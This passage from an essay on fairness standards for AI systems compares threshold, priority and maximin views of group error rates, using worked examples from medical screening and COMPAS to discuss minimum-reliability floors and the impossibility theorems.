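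Crisp agrees that Becky should have the money, but only because it would be kinder and she would enjoy it more. The claim about enjoyment seems to conflict with Temkin's description, in which Andrea never tires of finding money. Crisp's other reply is stronger. Suppose Temkin can't get the bill to Becky, but can kick it into a stream before Andrea reaches it. Temkin's view implies that there is some reason to do so, which Crisp can't accept. But this is the leveling-down objection again, and it will mostly persuade people who already accept that objection.

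So the negative thesis is at least defensible when everyone is doing very well, but it is less clear that a deployment standard can use it.

### Groups above the line, people below it

The negative thesis concerns inequality among people who are all above the threshold, like the residents of Beverly Hills. It doesn't cover cancer software that has 87% recall for one group and 96% for another, because those groups differ in how often people fall below the threshold. At 87% recall, 13 of every 100 patients with tumours get a false all-clear, and by any plausible standard those patients do not have enough.

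*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* builds a general theory on a similar point. It argues that because no real system achieves an ideal distribution, a fairness test should examine which groups bear the shortfalls. Suppose that 95% of a population has enough, and the remaining 5% make up the whole of one small group. This is plainly unfair to that group, though a sufficientarian might call the overall result good enough. The paper first suggests an equality standard, under which the same share of every group should reach the threshold for having enough. It also allows a floor, under which, say, at least 80% of each group must reach the threshold and differences above that don't count. It doesn't choose between the two, because people can reasonably disagree about whether unequal shares are themselves a sign of injustice.

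Anyone who cites Frankfurt or Crisp to defend "only a floor" would therefore have to argue that a group has enough when 87% of its members do, and neither philosopher's examples support that.

The paper also warns against applying a threshold to a group's average. In its example, 95% of a group have slightly less than they need to survive, while the other 5% have so much that the average is above the threshold. Similarly, if a dictation app gets 95% of words right for 80 speakers in a group and 45% for the other 20, the group's average is 85%. The app would meet an 85% minimum even though it is useless to a fifth of the group. A standard could instead require at least 85% accuracy for nine in ten speakers, which this app would fail. That kind of requirement works for a tool that each person uses many times, but makes little sense for a diagnosis that each patient gets once.

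### Reasons that change at the threshold

Shields replaces the negative thesis with a weaker claim. He argues that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that once they have enough, there is a shift in the nature of our reasons to benefit them further, though those reasons need not disappear. Timmer (2021) includes this view by defining sufficientarianism broadly, as the positive thesis plus either the negative thesis or the shift. According to *Why not More Equality?*, Shields is agnostic about inequality above the threshold rather than indifferent to it, and an agnostic may have pragmatic reasons to address insufficiency first.

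This fits a deployment standard better. If software fell below the floor for Y, a hospital could not excuse that by pointing to good results for X. Above the floor, the hospital could weigh further gains in reliability for Y against money, speed or results for X. A large gap could still count against the software, especially in hiring, where applicants from Y lose jobs because of it.

The shift means that a minimum standard need not ignore large gaps above it, but doesn't justify setting the minimum at 85% rather than 84%. Some thresholds mark a real change. For example, half a pill may cure nobody. But reliability usually improves smoothly, so a regulator who needs a number has to pick one, as with a speed limit. The choice is less arbitrary if the number marks the point where a tool starts to do more good than harm.

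A sharp line also leads to bad decisions near it. Suppose one model works for X 99% of the time and for Y 84.9%, and another works for X 86% of the time and for Y 85%. Only the second meets a floor of 85%, but choosing it over the first prevents one error per 1,000 tasks for Y and causes 130 more per 1,000 for X. Knight's *Enough Is Too Much* raises this kind of objection against sufficientarians who put enough before every other goal, citing the size of the benefits at stake and the number of people who would get them, among other things. Knight suggests they can respond by balancing sufficiency against other considerations. A regulator could do that with a fine that grows with the shortfall. The fine for the first model would be tiny, but the floor alone would no longer determine what a firm may release.

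Rewarding developers for the number of groups that pass would be worse. Shields discusses a version of sufficientarianism in which the goal is to get as many people as possible above the line, as in Frankfurt's example with the forty units. A developer with the same goal for groups would work on the group at 84% and neglect the group at 60%. Requiring every group to pass removes that incentive.

### Priority without a threshold

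The priority view, which Parfit set out in his lecture as an alternative to equality, uses no threshold. It holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse-off these people are". In the lecture's opening case, taken from Thomas Nagel, a parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish and gain substantially more than the second would in the city. An egalitarian might choose the city to narrow the gap between the children. On the priority view, the parent might choose it because the second child's gain counts for more, and would have the same reason if the first child did not exist. Since comparisons between people don't matter on this view, it gives no reason to level down.

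It is difficult to decide how much more a gain for the worse-served group should count. In the example with four candidate models and 1,000 users, moving from model 1 to model 2 adds four errors for X for each error it removes for Y, and moving from model 2 to model 3 adds twelve. If an error for Y counts less than four times as much as an error for X, model 1 is best. Model 2 is best between four and twelve times, and model 3 is best above twelve. Model 4, which is equally reliable for both groups, is not the best choice at any weight.

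Under any fixed weight, gains to a large enough group can also outweigh any loss to a small one. Suppose X has 80,000 users and Y still has 200. Improving model 1 by one percentage point for X prevents 800 errors. Making it wrong for every user in Y adds 168 errors, which count as 672 if each error for Y is weighted by four, so the gain to X outweighs the loss to Y. A floor would forbid this trade. That supports Casal's conclusion that sufficiency should supplement priority. The floor protects Y from being outweighed by a larger group, and priority ranks the models that pass.

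Maximin also forbids the trade, because in effect it gives the worst-served group unlimited weight. People often associate it with John Rawls, whose difference principle, in *A Theory of Justice*, requires society to make its least advantaged group as well off as possible. He argued for the principle partly by asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

Applying the principle to error rates is a loose use of Rawls, though. He was writing about how a society's basic institutions affect people's prospects, whereas the group a program serves worst may be well off in every other way. If a dictation app works worst for visiting foreign executives, maximin over error rates gives them priority, but the difference principle does not. A developer who adopts maximin alone also leaves out fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls ranked above the difference principle.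 An institution that denied people fair opportunities would fail his test even if it did the most for the poorest.

Average error rates cause trouble here too. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* points out that the people a system serves worst may belong to a group it serves well on average, in which case maximin over groups overlooks them. The paper suggests looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals. Rawls spoke of a representative member of the worst-off class, so computer scientists who apply maximin to groups are closer to him on this point than most philosophers are.

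### Leben's parole example

In *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, Leben (2020) treats correct predictions as goods to distribute and mistaken ones as burdens, and compares what different moral principles require. The example is a program that predicts which prisoners will reoffend if paroled.

| | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 600 | 200 |
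| Share who reoffend | 48% | 70% |
| Share labeled high risk | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 17% |
| Recall | 93% | 64% |

Egalitarians who hold designers responsible mainly for the results they intend would compare the labels and their precision, and find the groups equal. Egalitarians who care most about the people a program harms would compare false positive rates, and object. Leben's libertarian tolerates gaps in error rates up to the size of the gap that already existed in reoffending, which is 22 points here. The gap in false positives is within that limit, but the program misses 7% of white reoffenders and 36% of Black ones, and this 29-point gap exceeds it. A principle based on desert requires comparing prisoners who are alike in the respects for which they are responsible. If that means whether they would actually reoffend, the difference in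 recall is unjust under this principle.

Utilitarianism and maximin both require someone to put a value on each outcome. In Leben's illustration, detention has a value of −100 for a prisoner and his family, or −200 if he would not have reoffended, and release has a value of +100. For the public, detaining a dangerous prisoner has a value of +400 and releasing one has a value of −400. Leben also gives extra weight to some outcomes for Black prisoners.

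Even without those weights, if we count only the effects on prisoners and their families, the average outcome is −5 for both groups, so neither is worse off. Adding the effects on the public gives 162 per white prisoner and 75 per Black prisoner, which makes Black prisoners appear worse off, but this calculation credits prisoners with benefits that go to other people. We can't use maximin to identify the worst-off group until somebody decides whose benefits count, and error rates alone don't settle that.

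Leben gives the label "Prioritarian" to maximin, the rule of doing the best possible for the worst-off group, although Parfit's priority view doesn't require maximin. None of the principles in Leben's paper sets a minimum for each group. The libertarian principle comes closest because it sets a limit and allows any gap within it, but that limit applies to differences between groups rather than to each group's own level.

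### When a floor blocks an improvement

A floor gives developers no reason to level down, but a regulator can still do so by enforcing one. Suppose current practice gets 80% of cases right for X and 70% for Y, and the only new system ready for release is model 1, which gets 96% and 84% right. A floor of 85% would block its release. Among the 1,000 users, current practice would then continue to produce 220 errors, where model 1 would have made 64. Y, the group the floor is meant to protect, would have 60 errors instead of 32.

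The harm may be temporary. Suppose the rejection pushes the developer to build model 2, at 93% and 87%, which it would not otherwise have built. Y loses 14 points of reliability for each month of waiting and gains back three for each month with model 2, so Y needs 14 months of use to make up for a three-month delay. X never makes up its loss. If the regulator waives the floor whenever enforcement would hurt somebody, the next developer will also take it less seriously.

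One remedy is to set the floor relative to the available alternative. If $a_g$ is the reliability that group $g$ would get without the system, the standard becomes

$$r_g \ge a_g \text{ for every group } g$$

Model 1 passes easily. This rule never blocks a system that is at least as good as current practice for every group. However, it sets the lowest bar for the group that gets the worst service now. A system at 96% for X and 70% for Y would pass without improving on current practice for Y. The regulator could instead set the bar for all groups at 80%, the level the best-served group gets today. But any bar above what a group gets now can block a system that would help that group. Model 1 would still pass, but a system at 96% for X and 78% for Y would fail, even though it would be eight points better for Y than current practice.

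The alternative to using AI also depends on who bears the errors. Without screening software, a patient would see a doctor, who also misses tumours. But an innocent person flagged by a police face search might otherwise never have come under suspicion. A floor set relative to that alternative may therefore be lenient in a clinic and very strict in a police station, which seems right.

Restricted release is another option, but it helps only in some cases. If the regulator allows model 1 for X but not for Y, X gets 96% and Y stays at 70%. X does better than under a complete ban, Y does no better, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 26. Y would do better with model 1, even though it fails the standard. Withholding a system from Y makes sense when it is worse for them than what they already have, for example if it gets 96% for X and 65% for Y. Even then, a hospital will struggle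 to justify refusing a tool to some patients because of their skin tone. Restricting what the system does is often more sensible than restricting which patients it serves. A hospital might, for instance, let the software flag extra cases for a doctor but never clear a patient by itself.

Warnings let the people affected decide for themselves, provided they have a choice. A warning should also give the alternative's accuracy, because "less accurate for your group" is true of model 1 but could scare users in Y back to a service that is 14 points worse. Warnings don't help the suspect in a face search, who doesn't choose the software.

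A regulator can also allow release and set a deadline for repair. Users get the benefit at once, and the developer has to bring Y up to 85% within, say, a year. But if Y is still at 84% when the year ends, withdrawing the model would send both groups back to 80% and 70%, and the developer knows the regulator won't want to do that. A fine is a more believable threat because it doesn't take anything away from users.

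### Choosing the level

The harm of an error gives the most principled starting point. Let a correct result be worth $B$ to a person and an error cost $C$, compared with not using the system at all. The system does more good than harm on average when $rB > (1-r)C$, so the floor should be at least

$$t = \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If an error does as much harm ($C$) as a correct result does good ($B$), the break-even point is 50%. If it does nineteen times as much harm, the break-even point is 95%. Setting the minimum this way partly answers the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary, although estimates of $B$ and $C$ will be rough, and Leben acknowledges that comparing one person's benefits with another's is notoriously difficult.

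The same formula can require different floors for different groups. Suppose most patients in X can easily get a second opinion, so an error harms them four times as much as a correct result helps them. If patients in Y rarely can, and an error harms them nine times as much as a correct result helps them, X needs 80% reliability and Y needs 90%. A uniform floor of 85% would be too strict for X and too lax for Y. Equal reliability would not protect the two groups equally either.

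Human performance is easier to measure and explain, but the regulator has to choose which humans to use as the benchmark. A typical doctor may be the right comparison for a clinic that has one. Requiring software to match a leading specialist would keep useful software from patients who will never see a specialist. Human performance may also be worse for Y, in which case a benchmark measured separately for each group would carry existing neglect into the new standard.

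A regulator could instead set the minimum at the best achievable level. Among the four candidate models that is 88%, which leads to the same choice as maximin. The regulator seldom knows what is achievable until someone has done it, but once one product reaches a level, it is hard for competitors to say that they can't. The replacement for the British police software provides this kind of evidence about what is achievable. A floor based on the best existing product also rises as technology improves, unlike one based on harm. It may demand small gains for Y at the expense of large losses for X, which is the usual complaint about maximin, so it would need an exception for such cases.

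People who live with the errors should probably have some say in what the standard requires. Patients may worry more about a missed cancer, or less about a false alarm, than the engineers who set the software's cut-off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* argues that it seems unreasonable to impose fairness that makes every group worse off, especially when the groups refuse it. The argument is against requiring equality, but it applies just as well to a minimum that blocks model 1. Consultation has limits, since people used to bad service may settle for too little, and a majority within a group may accept a risk that falls mainly on a few of its members.

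A standard can combine these methods by setting more than one threshold. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, re-examines Crisp's case and proposes two thresholds instead of one. A regulator could similarly set a lower threshold at what each group would get without the system and a higher one based on the harm of an error or the best existing product. A system below the lower threshold for a group could not be released to that group, while one between the two could be released with a deadline and a fine. If the higher threshold were 85%, model 1 could be released to patients now, but its developer would have to raise its score for Y by one point. A system at 96% for X and 69% for Y would not be available to Y, however much X gained from it.

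## Can every equality requirement be met at once, and do minimums escape the problem?

Each of the four candidate models had a single reliability score per group, but a regulator usually cares about several measures. Equality on some measures can make equality on another impossible.

### The COMPAS dispute

This problem became famous through COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that the program's precision was about the same for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

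Both sides' numbers were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups have different base rates, a program with equal precision for both cannot also have equal error rates. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. These base rates may themselves be wrong, because the data only records people who were caught, and the police may not catch reoffenders in both groups equally often.

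The conflict is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and showed that these definitions could not all be met at once.

### Where the conflict comes from

Suppose a share $p$ of a group has the condition and the program's recall is $R$. True positives then make up $pR$ of the group. If the false positive rate is $\text{FPR}$, false positives make up $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. Precision (PPV, for positive predictive value) is therefore

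$$\text{PPV} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Solving for the false positive rate gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times R$$

This formula holds in every group for any program that gives yes-or-no answers. If two groups have the same precision and recall, only the first factor can differ, so the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate.

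For example, suppose half of X and a fifth of Y have a disease, and a program has 80% precision and 80% recall for both. Among 1,000 people from each group:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| True cases found | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People without the disease | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Healthy people in X get false alarms four times as often as healthy people in Y. A developer can change this ratio only by letting precision or recall differ between the groups.

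Chouldechova showed that precision, recall and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ. For yes-or-no answers, the exception is slightly wider than perfect prediction, the one people usually give. A program that never raises a false alarm and misses a fifth of the true cases in each group has 100% precision, 80% recall and a false positive rate of zero in both.

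The developer still has to choose which measure to leave unequal, and some choices have serious drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same 59% precision and the same false positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a different choice, with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With one cut-off for both groups, the program's precision is similar, at 73.1% for A and 68.5% for B. But its false positive rate is 26.7% for A and 9.3% for B, and it misses 28.2% of true cases in A and 52.6% in B. Lowering the cut-off for B brings both of its error rates to about 27%, close to A's. By the formula above, B's precision then falls to about 54%.

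### The same conflict in risk scores

COMPAS gives scores, which courts can use without turning them into a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in both groups.
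- People who don't have it get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. This result applies to any method of producing the scores, including human judgment as well as software.

The proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the condition and $y$ the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

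$$(1-p)x + py = p$$

With base rates of 50% and 20%, this gives two equations, $0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$ and $0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2$. The second and third conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both equations, and the only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. Everyone without the condition must score 0 and everyone with it must score 1, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$, then either the base rates differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or people with the condition have an average score of at least $1 - f(\varepsilon)$ in both groups, where

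$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\left(1,\ 3\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right)$$

This restriction is looser than it sounds, because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself. An error of 1% gives $f = 0.105$, so the theorem does not rule out success when base rates differ by 10 points. With an error of 5%, it does not rule out success even when they differ by 31 points. That doesn't mean a developer can build such a program.

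### Why floors are different

In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, suppose the standard requires at least 80% recall, at least 80% precision and a false positive rate of at most 20% for every group. The program passes for both X and Y. The formula links the measures within one group, and it causes a contradiction only when a standard also requires equal results across groups with different base rates. Minimums are checked separately for each group, so the impossibility theorems do not rule out meeting several at once.

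But a floor on precision is much harder to meet for groups in which the condition is rare. With precision and recall both at 80%, the false positive rate has to be:

| Base rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.41% |

In the last row, 200 people out of 10,000 have the condition. The program finds 160 of them and can raise only 40 false alarms among the other 9,800 people. A model with a false positive rate of 5%, which was good enough for Y, would raise 490 false alarms, for a precision of about 25%. The developer could raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but the model would then find fewer true cases and fall below the recall floor.

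The obstacle here is the quality of the model, which better data or a better test might improve. A better model still wouldn't achieve strict equality unless it eliminated false alarms. If the developer raises precision and recall from 80% to 95% for both X and Y, the false positive rates fall to 5% and 1.25%, but X's rate is still four times Y's. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75, so a limit on the difference also gets easier to meet as models improve, while a limit on the ratio of false positive rates does not.

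Some models can't improve enough, however much data they are given. Whether a defendant reoffends, for example, depends partly on events that nobody can foresee at the hearing. In the simulation with groups A and B, the program would meet a standard of 70% recall and 65% precision for A. It would miss that standard for B at either cut-off, because recall is 47% at the higher one and precision is 54% at the lower one. If no better model is possible, the regulator has to lower the minimum or do without the software for that purpose.

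The first row of the table shows the risk of relying on precision alone. If 80% of a group has the condition, a program can reach 80% precision while flagging 80% of the people who don't have it. In a group with a high base rate, people without the condition therefore need the protection of a separate limit on false positives.

Floors can still contradict each other if one of them concerns something other than reliability. Suppose only a fifth of Y's loan applicants would repay, and a regulator requires a bank to approve at least 30% of each group's applicants and to be right about at least 80% of those it approves in each group. Even if the bank knew exactly who would repay, at most 67% of the applicants it approved from Y would do so.

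A standard can also set a minimum for every group on one measure and limit the gap between groups on another. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before deployment, limits the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups to five points on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It also caps average calibration error at ten points in every group. Neither rule requires equal false positive rates, so the theorems don't rule out meeting both.

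### How much a tolerance helps

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argued that the impossibility results matter less in practice because people who use these systems rarely insist on exact equality. They calculated which combinations of precision, false positive rate and missed cases are possible if each may differ between groups by up to five points. They found many such combinations when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20.

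They then searched for solutions in five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans. In 29 of 32 comparisons, they found a set of people to flag that kept all three gaps within the tolerance. Low base rates made this harder. They found no solution for a German exam with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. They found solutions for US commuting times, where base rates differed by up to 21 points between racial groups but were closer to 50%.

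These results are encouraging, but the search used people whose outcomes were already known and was free to flag any of them. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) object that this assumes a model can produce any set of answers on the test data. A real model can only separate people as well as its information allows.

The level of performance matters a lot in the example with X and Y. If precision and recall must stay within 2.5 points of 80% for both groups, the closest possible false positive rates are about 16% and 6%, so a five-point tolerance on every measure is not enough to meet all the requirements at once.

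Jiang and Dobriban trained a neural network on the COMPAS data and worked out which combinations of recall and false positive rate it could reach for each group. They then chose the most accurate combination that kept four gaps within about five points. This required replacing some of the model's predictions at random. The table gives the gaps between the two groups, in points.

| Measure | Before | After |
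|---|---|---|
| Share rated high risk | 28 | 5 |
| Recall | 27 | 3 |
| False positive rate | 19 | 5 |
| Precision | 7 | 7 |
| Share of people rated low risk who reoffend | 3 | 15 |

Accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. That was close to the best possible under these limits, since even a version given the test answers reached only 62%. The gap in the last row was not among the four they limited, and it became five times as large. On US income data with five groups, they limited that gap too, along with those in recall and precision, to ten points each. Accuracy then fell from 78% to about 57%. A tolerance makes it possible to satisfy several equality requirements together, but it can greatly reduce accuracy, and a gap may grow on a measure that the standard leaves out.

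Equal selection rates are especially expensive to combine with equal error rates. Smola and Smola prove that the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate must be at least

$$|p_X - p_Y| \times |R - \text{FPR}|$$

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a program has 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, the two gaps must add up to at least 18 points. If a standard allowed only five points for each gap, recall could exceed the false positive rate by at most 33 points. To comply, a program that found 60% of true cases would have to flag at least 27% of everyone else. The standard would therefore reject the first program while accepting less accurate ones like this.

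Smola and Smola also prove that a program can pass any finite list of equality tests and still fail another one, as long as the data differs between the groups. Passing the list therefore can't certify a program as fair in general. This should not worry a regulator too much, because many of the further tests would measure things nobody cares about. Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people the program affects.

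How tight a tolerance can sensibly be also depends on how accurate the scores are. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions with equal precision, and shows that the method at most doubles any calibration error. If scores are off by up to three points, precision could differ between groups by up to six, so a developer using the method could not promise to keep the difference within five points.

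Another way to avoid the conflict is to change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider decisions that people can anticipate, such as an audit that leads to a fine. In their model, an agency first equalises the error rates, then adjusts the fines until both groups comply equally often. Precision then becomes equal as well. However, the same decision may now carry a bigger fine for one group than for the other. Some countries already scale fines to income, but a fine that depended on race would be very hard to defend. The approach also works only for things that people can choose, so it wouldn't help with a diagnosis such as whether someone has a tumour.

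### Coins in two rooms

All of this assumes that unequal error rates are worth avoiding. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that they don't show a program to be unfair. He imagines people who are each given a weighted coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

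| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The figures assume that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. The program ignores which room a person is in, and nobody could make better predictions. Hedden concludes that the program is perfectly fair, even though it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, all except calibration within groups. Since the base rates are equal, the impossibility theorems can't explain the gaps either.

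They arise because room A has mostly clear cases, while everyone in room B is close to 50%. This is called infra-marginality, and Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel brought it into the debate about algorithms. On their view, a program treats groups alike if it treats borderline cases alike, for example by detaining everyone above the same level of risk. Error rates also depend on how many people are far from the cut-off, so they can differ between groups even when it is the same for everyone. In the abstract for a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel says that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect, and that treating people of similar risk similarly is often better.

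Hedden admits that the rooms are unlike race or gender, which affect people's lives and have a history of oppression behind them. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, but not proof. His critics Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi go further and argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hertweck (2023) summarises their paper in *People are not coins*.

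Unlike a coin's label, which contains everything anyone could know about how the coin will land, a medical program's score depends on what somebody chose to measure. This difference seems especially important for a regulator. Patients from Y may all look borderline because their disease is hard to predict, or because nobody developed the blood test that would separate the sick from the healthy. Both cases can produce calibrated scores and the same error rates. In the second case, Y's patients have a legitimate complaint, which Lazar and Stone's principle of predictive justice would support if Y is a disadvantaged group. Unequal error rates are therefore a good reason to investigate, but they can't establish which case applies.

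Hedden's argument is a weaker objection to minimums. In room B the program finds only 60% of the heads, so it would fail a minimum of 80%, although it is fair by Hedden's account and nobody could improve it. A program can be fair and still not be reliable enough to use. Similarly, a regulator can refuse to let a hospital rely on a test that misses 40% of tumours in one group because the test isn't good enough for those patients, without accusing anyone of unfairness.

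### Is calibration any better?

Hedden's example doesn't count against calibration, but Goel says calibration provides little guarantee of equitable decisions. A program that gave every patient in X a score of 50% and every patient in Y a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated if those were the groups' base rates of disease. If doctors treated everyone above 30%, all of X would get treatment, including the healthy, and none of Y would, including the sick. A minimum recall for each group would rule this out, because recall in Y would be zero.

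The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he argues that we don't consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Suppose an employer tests applicants from groups X and Y. Half of those from X and a fifth of those from Y are suitable for the job, and in both groups 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones pass. Someone from X who passes then has an 80% chance of being suitable, but someone from Y who passes has only a 50% chance. To make these chances equal, the employer would have to set a higher pass mark for Y, which many people would call discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen's defence in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* does not, however, cover a lack of calibration caused by something other than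 different base rates. If a pass meant less for Y because the examiners marked Y's papers carelessly, applicants could still object.

Hedden and Lippert-Rasmussen both make it harder to defend an equality standard on the grounds that unequal numbers are unfair in themselves. A regulator could still defend it on other grounds, such as competition for jobs or the stigma of repeated false matches, but these depend on what happens to people after the program produces a result. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a nebulous relationship with such outcomes. This applies to minimums too, because a program with 90% recall does little for a patient whose hospital takes six months to follow up on the result.

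## Why do equality constraints make some groups worse off in practice?

The impossibility theorems don't rule out a standard that equalises only one measure, but a developer can still meet such a standard by making the system worse for some people. An equality constraint requires two groups' rates to match but doesn't set the level. If the developer picks the most accurate model that complies, the shared level usually lies between the two original rates, so one group gains and the other loses.

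### Meeting in the middle

Suppose a program gives calibrated scores for a cancer, and 100 patients in each of two groups have it.

| Group | Score | Patients | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 78% | 100 | 78 |
| X | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| X | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Y | 80% | 75 | 60 |
| Y | 45% | 40 | 18 |
| Y | 30% | 40 | 12 |
| Y | 10% | 100 | 10 |

Flagging everyone above 50% produces the fewest errors, 95 among the 475 patients. It finds 90 of the 100 cancers in X and 60 of the 100 in Y. Suppose a standard requires equal recall, and the developer looks for the way to comply that adds the fewest errors.

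Flagging a patient whose score is $p$ has a chance $p$ of preventing a missed cancer and a chance $1-p$ of raising a false alarm. For patients below the 50% cut-off, flagging therefore adds

$$\frac{1-2p}{p}$$

errors for each extra cancer found. Clearing patients above the cut-off adds $(2p-1)/p$ errors for each extra cancer missed. Both figures are close to zero near 50%, where the program is least certain, and grow with distance from it.

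Flagging Y's 40 patients at 45% risk raises Y's recall to 78% and adds 0.22 errors per cancer found, the fewest of any available change. Raising Y's recall further would mean flagging its patients at 30% risk, which adds 1.33 errors per cancer found. No longer flagging X's 20 patients at 60% risk adds only 0.33 errors per cancer missed, so the most accurate way to close the rest of the gap is to lower X's recall to 78%.

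| Rule | Recall for X | Recall for Y | Missed cancers | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 50% | 90% | 60% | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Equal recall, fewest errors | 78% | 78% | 44 | 59 | 103 |
| Floor of 78% recall | 90% | 78% | 32 | 67 | 99 |
| Y raised to X's level | 90% | 90% | 20 | 95 | 115 |

Missing 12 more cancers in X does not help Y, whose recall would be 78% either way. Leaving X alone would result in 99 errors instead of 103, but that would violate the equality constraint. The only people who benefit from this step are eight healthy patients in X, who avoid a false alarm.

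Giving more weight to missed cancers doesn't remove the problem. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine false alarms, the best cut-off falls from 50% to 10%. The least harmful decisions to change are then those for patients whose estimated risk is just above or just below 10%, again in both groups.

### Separate cut-offs and coin tosses

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best way to comply in general, using decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. They valued a decision rule $d$ at

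$$u(d,c) = \mathbb{E}[Y\,d(X)] - c\,\mathbb{E}[d(X)]$$

where $X$ here stands for what the court knows about a defendant, $d(X)$ is 1 if the rule detains that defendant, $Y$ is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime after release, and $c$ is the cost of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. Without any constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above $c$. If the rule must detain the same share of each group, or have the same false positive rate for each, the best rule has a separate cut-off for each group. It might detain white defendants above a risk of 10% and Black defendants above 20%.

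The argument for false positive rates rests on changing which defendants are detained. Suppose a rule detains 100 people with a 20% risk while releasing people in the same group with a 50% risk. Of the 100, 80 would have committed no violent crime. The court could release them all and instead detain 160 people at 50% risk, 80 of whom would also have committed no violent crime. The false positive rate stays the same, but the court prevents 80 crimes instead of 20. The court can make such a swap unless the rule has a clean risk cut-off in each group.

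The result assumes that risk estimates are accurate and that a violent crime or a detention counts the same whoever is involved. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* points out that, under those assumptions, taking from the better-served group while giving to the worse-served one is provably the best way to satisfy the constraint. That doesn't make the constraint worth satisfying, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves present the result as a cost of fairness.

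Equalising both recall and the false positive rate (equalized odds) can be harsher. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to impose it on a trained model by adjusting the model's outputs. One cut-off per group is enough to match recall alone, but there may be no useful pair of cut-offs that matches both rates, in which case the method makes some decisions at random.

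A program that outputs only yes or no might find 90% of true cases in group X and 70% in group Y, with a 10% false positive rate in both. If the developer has only that output, she can't find more cases in Y without raising more false alarms there. To equalize both rates at Y's current level, she has to make the decisions for X worse. She could follow the program for a random 75% of people in X and ignore it for the rest, randomly flagging 2.5% of the whole group and clearing the other 22.5%. This would lower X's recall to 70% and keep its false positive rate at 10%, matching Y's rates without improving them.

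*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) raises two further objections to randomizing. The lottery ignores the scores of people who fall between its cut-offs, even if those scores are accurate. The method may also offer people in one group odds of a favourable decision that are unavailable to people in another.

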